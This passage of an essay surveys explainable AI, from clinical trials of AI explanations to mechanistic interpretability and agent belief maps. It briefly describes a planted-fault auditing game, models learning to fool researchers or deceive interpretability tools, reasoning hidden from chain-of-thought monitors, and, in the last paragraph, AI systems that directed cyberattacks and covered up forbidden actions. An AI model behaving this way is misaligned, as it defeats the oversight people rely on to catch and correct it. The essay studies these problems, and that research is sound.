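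The study is also relevant to his questionnaire. Participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 out of 5 before the task and 3.8 after it. When the researchers told them how they had done, the average fell to 3.5. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said better. Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

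Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions, but their study can't isolate this effect because no group judged the predictions without explanations. Some participants may simply have been inclined to say yes. They also acknowledge that crowdworkers looking at unfamiliar birds differ greatly from experts using a real system. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people for ratings too fine-grained to be reliable and presented the prototype methods differently from how they actually work. These objections mostly concern ProtoPNet and ProtoTree and don't undermine the GradCAM result.

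### Trials with doctors

The most encouraging clinical result comes from written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 real cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked unaided. The other three received advice from GPT-4, by then a three-year-old model, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possibilities, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, though the confidence interval for this difference comes close to zero (0.3 to 14.2).

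Some of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a diagnosis alone. The researchers still found an advantage for the step-by-step format after adjusting for this in a regression. But the advantage was not significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this restriction excludes the cases in which the format made the most difference.

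When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they had seen the step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% if they had seen the plain output, and 80.0% if they had seen the ranked list. These figures give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' belief that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. Radiologists were about as likely to follow the advice whether or not the explanation was correct.

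Other trials give mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and reduced it in two. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy rose for 34 of them and fell for 20.

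There is less evidence for heatmaps than for the written explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain. The same review reports a randomised comparison with 118 non-experts, in which counterfactual explanations did better than LIME or the Berlin group's LRP on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This result fits Holzinger's preference for "what-if" questions, although much of the evidence again came from questionnaires.

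These trials support Holzinger's view that researchers must test explanations on the people who will use them. They also show that his scale is a poor substitute for such tests, because an explanation can satisfy doctors without making them better at rejecting bad advice.

### Whether people can still oversee AI

In 2019, Holzinger and his co-authors argued that medical experts must be able to understand and retrace a machine's decision on demand. But in a 2024 editorial, *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, Holzinger, Kurt Zatloukal and Heimo Müller accepted that complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts, because large neural networks and generative AI have become too complex for people to follow. They still thought that well-chosen interventions, combining human and machine abilities, could preserve accountability and safety.

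This does not change the definition of causability, since it always referred to a specified level of understanding for a specified use. But it means giving up the hope that an expert could retrace any decision. It also makes the human in the loop harder to defend as a general safeguard, because a person who cannot follow a system may approve its mistakes, as many HIVE participants did.

Holzinger still pursues the programme. *Research Frontiers in Machine Learning & Knowledge Extraction* (2025), a research agenda he wrote with several colleagues, retains human oversight and the human in the loop, and calls for explanations that separate causes from correlations. It also envisages models that are transparent by design, which brings him closer to the advice from Rudin that he rejected in 2021. It still lists standard measures of whether an explanation is plausible, and of whether users trust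 a system to the right degree, as things to develop.

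## The mechanistic and alignment case, and where the three views part

Chris Olah's team at OpenAI wanted to work out, step by step, what a trained network computes from its weights and its activations (the values its units take on a given input), not just explain single decisions. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) based this programme on three claims: that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect those features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. A feature is something the network detects, such as a dog's head, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that join them. The article appeared in March 2020, four months before the workshop.

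One circuit that the team found in many image networks shows how this differs from attribution. The network detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combines the results to recognise a dog facing either way. A heatmap would highlight the dog in both cases but would not show that the network detects each direction separately.

Part of the motivation was alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described four ways Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer. Hubinger wrote the post after much discussion with Olah but warned that it was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

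Olah put auditing first. Before releasing a model, developers would inspect what it had learned, and if it had learned a dangerous aim in place of the intended one, they would discard the model and try again. His team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher must then work out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. Attribution is badly suited to this game because it explains decisions on the available inputs, so it can expose a fault only if some of those inputs trigger it. The Berlin group found the source tag on the horse pictures because the tag was in their data, but an unintended aim might affect a model's behavior only in situations that never came up in testing.

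The other three benefits were more speculative. Developers who understood why models worked could design them deliberately instead of by trial and error. They could also reward a model during training for how it reached an answer, although Olah and his co-authors had warned that this might teach the model to fool researchers by looking right in their interface. Finally, they could build "microscopes", models that only learn to predict, and extract knowledge from them without letting them act. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents.

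Hubinger made auditing conditional on the AI not actively trying to deceive the tools. This condition excludes the case that worries many alignment researchers most.

### What counts as success

The horse classifier shows how the three views differ. The heatmaps succeeded by Samek's criterion because they led researchers to a fault they could confirm. Holzinger would ask whether the people relying on the classifier came to understand it well enough for their purpose. A mechanistic researcher would ask which features detect the tag and how they raise the score for "horse", then test the answer by switching those features off and checking whether the score fell as predicted.

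An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Olah imagined a kind of reverse compilation that turns a network into code people can read. According to Hubinger, Olah thought the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. Such code could be completely faithful and still useless to a doctor with a patient waiting. In the trial with radiologists, by contrast, GPT-4's written reasoning was associated with higher accuracy, although nobody had established that the text described the model's actual computation.

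Samek's test is closer to the mechanistic one than it looks. The Berlin researchers repaired CLIP by removing the internal features that responded most to text, so they too changed the inside of a network and checked the result. A mechanistic account would go further and explain how the network computes those features and what else depends on them. Olah contrasted his aim with work that approximates what networks do "in particular cases", a fair description of most attribution.

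### Whether an agent's aims can be read after training

The disagreement has practical consequences for agents, because people often most want to know what an agent is trying to bring about. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) observed in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that existing explanations showed what in the current scene drove an agent to act, but not what it expected the action to achieve. In a contributed talk at XXAI, Yau presented the group's proof that general post-hoc methods cannot supply this second kind of explanation in standard reinforcement learning.

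The proof concerns agents that learn Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that an agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. Suppose an agent makes two moves, each either up or down. Going up twice or down twice earns 2, and one move each way earns 1. Both first moves then have a Q-value of 2, so we can't tell from the Q-values at the start whether the agent expects to go up twice or down twice.

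The result is narrower than the talk's abstract suggests. Someone with the agent's whole table of values and a map of the game could see that, after one move up, a second is worth 2 and a move down only 1. They could follow the larger numbers to the end of the route, and only the tie at the fork would remain unresolved. But Yau and colleagues point out that simulating an agent shows what it will do, which may differ from what it learned to expect when the environment is random or has changed since training, or when the agent learned from unrepresentative experience. For example, a Q-value of 1 could stand for a guaranteed reward of 1 or for an even chance of 2 or nothing.

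Their remedy is to record the missing information during training. Alongside each Q-value, the agent keeps a "belief map", H, which holds the number of times it expects to reach each later combination of situation and action, with distant visits counting for less if the agent discounts the future. Training updates H by the same rule as Q, so the two stay consistent:

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] · R(s′, a′)

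Here R is the reward for each combination, and the sum runs over all of them. At the fork, the map for going up contains one visit to the fork, worth 0, and one to the upper branch, worth 2. The map for going down contains one visit to the fork and one to the lower branch, again worth 0 and 2. Both maps add up to 2 but show different futures. The equation holds exactly if the agent stores its values in a table and both Q and H start at zero. With neural networks, which start from random weights, the equation is no longer guaranteed to hold, and the map is an approximation.

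In blackjack, the group deliberately trained one agent on a small, fixed set of past games. Its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust, which explained why it stopped taking cards too early. In a game where a taxi must fetch and deliver a passenger, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different, equally good routes, so the ambiguity in the proof also occurs in practice. Both problems are small, and Yau and colleagues say their method works best where a table of values would be enough. They also warn that attributing the wrong intention to an agent could lead people to "correct" it in harmful ways.

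The proof rules out inferring the expected future from a value estimate, but it does not cover methods that read internal activations. Yau and colleagues say they do not try to understand the internal computations behind the values. For an agent that is only a table of values, this makes no difference, because the table contains nothing else. A neural network has layers between what it observes and the value it produces, and those layers may hold information about the future that the final number discards. But a network could also learn good values without representing the future, so researchers have to check each agent.

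Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took this empirical approach in *Understanding RL Vision*, a few months after the workshop. They studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and traps to collect a coin. They edited the agent's network based on their analysis of it, then checked which hazards made the edited agents fail. These failures tested whether the analysis was right. The mechanistic view requires this kind of evidence, which a convincing heatmap or a satisfied user cannot replace.

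It is better evidence of which hazards the agent recognises than of what the agent is trying to do. Later experiments with CoinRun showed why the difference matters. An agent trained to collect the coin was better described as trying to reach the end of the level, where the coin had always been. The two aims had earned the same reward during training, much like the two branches of the fork. Distinguishing them required either levels with the coin somewhere else or an analysis of the network that could identify the aim itself.

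Hilton and colleagues also suggested that agents become more interpretable as their training environments become more diverse. Their results depended on CoinRun generating its levels automatically. If they are right, the method may work better on agents trained on varied tasks than on those trained on only one small maze.

Bastani's approach avoids the need to decipher a network, because the agent's policy, the rule that selects its actions, is itself readable. Bastani told the workshop that such policies are easier to debug and formally verify, and cope better with new environments, but are hard to learn. Bastani's earlier work on extracting policies from networks produced a decision tree that provably never loses at a toy version of the game Pong. A readable policy still doesn't specify the agent's aim, but knowing the aim matters less if someone can prove what the policy will do in every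 situation. However, many tasks may have no good policy short enough to read.

### How much contact there was

The two communities had some contact through the 2020 CVPR tutorial. The book's editorial shows very little of this contact. Its 42 references include Olah's 2017 article on feature visualization but no paper on circuits, although *Zoom In* had been out for two years. Yau and colleagues cite the original LRP paper and several other attribution methods, but nothing by Olah's team.

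Alignment researchers heard about circuits from people they already read. Hubinger's post introducing *Zoom In* recommended the article as a set of concrete, testable claims on which a field might be built. Alignment researchers also read academic work on explanation. In April 2021, a post that linked to Hubinger's account of Olah summarized 70 recent papers on interpretable machine learning. But there is little sign of XXAI in the mechanistic work on agents. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, cites two papers as motivation for its part on reinforcement learning, *Understanding RL Vision* and a study of chess knowledge in the program AlphaZero. Neither came from the workshop. The list's author admits to being no expert on reinforcement learning, so the omission may reflect unfamiliarity more than a judgement of the work.

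LRP eventually reached mechanistic research on language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which identifies concepts in a model's intermediate layers that the model could soon put into words. By measuring and altering these representations, the Anthropic team found reasoning that did not appear in the model's output. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in a text. Each Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each internal value would affect each later one. Some positions give very noisy results, which spoil the average.

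Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns weights that mostly serve to discard clusters with poor readings. It also borrows from another variant, the R-lens, which uses LRP on the backward pass that produces the Jacobians. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

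This is real convergence on a method, but it isn't evidence that the xxAI book caused it, since LRP was seven years old when the book appeared. The Berlin group also used LRP for a different purpose, to produce the explanation itself, whereas here it is one component of a tool for reading a model's internal states.

### Mechanistic work in late 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much of a network they can hope to understand. A well-known obstacle was that some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the original.

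Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Understanding RL Vision*, had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network used in the early circuits work. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Olah had predicted in 2019 that better models would have clearer concepts, reasoning that weaker ones lacked the capacity to express them. Cammarata's result supports the prediction but not the reasoning, because the model's size stayed the same.

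The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, but work on language models also supports it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these generally represented related concepts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a blog post by testingthewaters (2026), praised Goodfire's work but noted that nobody knows whether its techniques apply to the leading laboratories' models, whose architectures are not public.

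Critics of XAI have questioned whether explanation is the right goal. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a paper whose title is very close to the book's, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call for a "paradigm shift". The roughly fifty co-authors include Amir-Hossein Karimi, who contributed to both the workshop and the book, and Alice Xiang, who co-wrote the account of the Partnership on AI's meeting. They argue that if an explanation were completely faithful to a model, the model would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. Any explanation of a real black box must therefore be unfaithful, or of unknown faithfulness. This argument is persuasive for LIME, which fits a second, simpler model. It is less persuasive for NEON, which rewrites a model exactly and leaves doubt only about how it divides up the score.

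Afroogh and colleagues criticize explanations meant to win users' trust. They set aside debugging and better performance as secondary benefits, which exempts the uses for which the Berlin group has its best evidence. The criticism applies more directly to Holzinger's side of the field. They cite a study by Hoffman of 34 XAI systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most of the systems gave shallow explanations, and developers made the least use of interactive explanations, the kind that most improved users' understanding. Afroogh and colleagues want experts to certify systems by checking predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of relying on post-hoc explanation. They still see a role for systems adapted to particular users and for technical study of a model's internals.

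Checking outputs may not be enough for the most capable systems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports growing concern at Anthropic that people will catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes, because more of its thinking happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor activations directly.

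The team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components, which was close to Olah's original aim. Over the past year it has given more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's mechanistic team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems and measuring progress empirically. Both teams have thus come closer to Samek's demand for a measurable advantage, although they want safer AI rather than a smaller or more accurate classifier.

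Some of the new work investigates misconduct that has already happened. Lindsey mentions AI systems that directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and others that tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which features of the situation drove its decision. They also have to explain the causes in terms the public can follow, which brings back Holzinger's question of whether the person receiving an explanation understands it.
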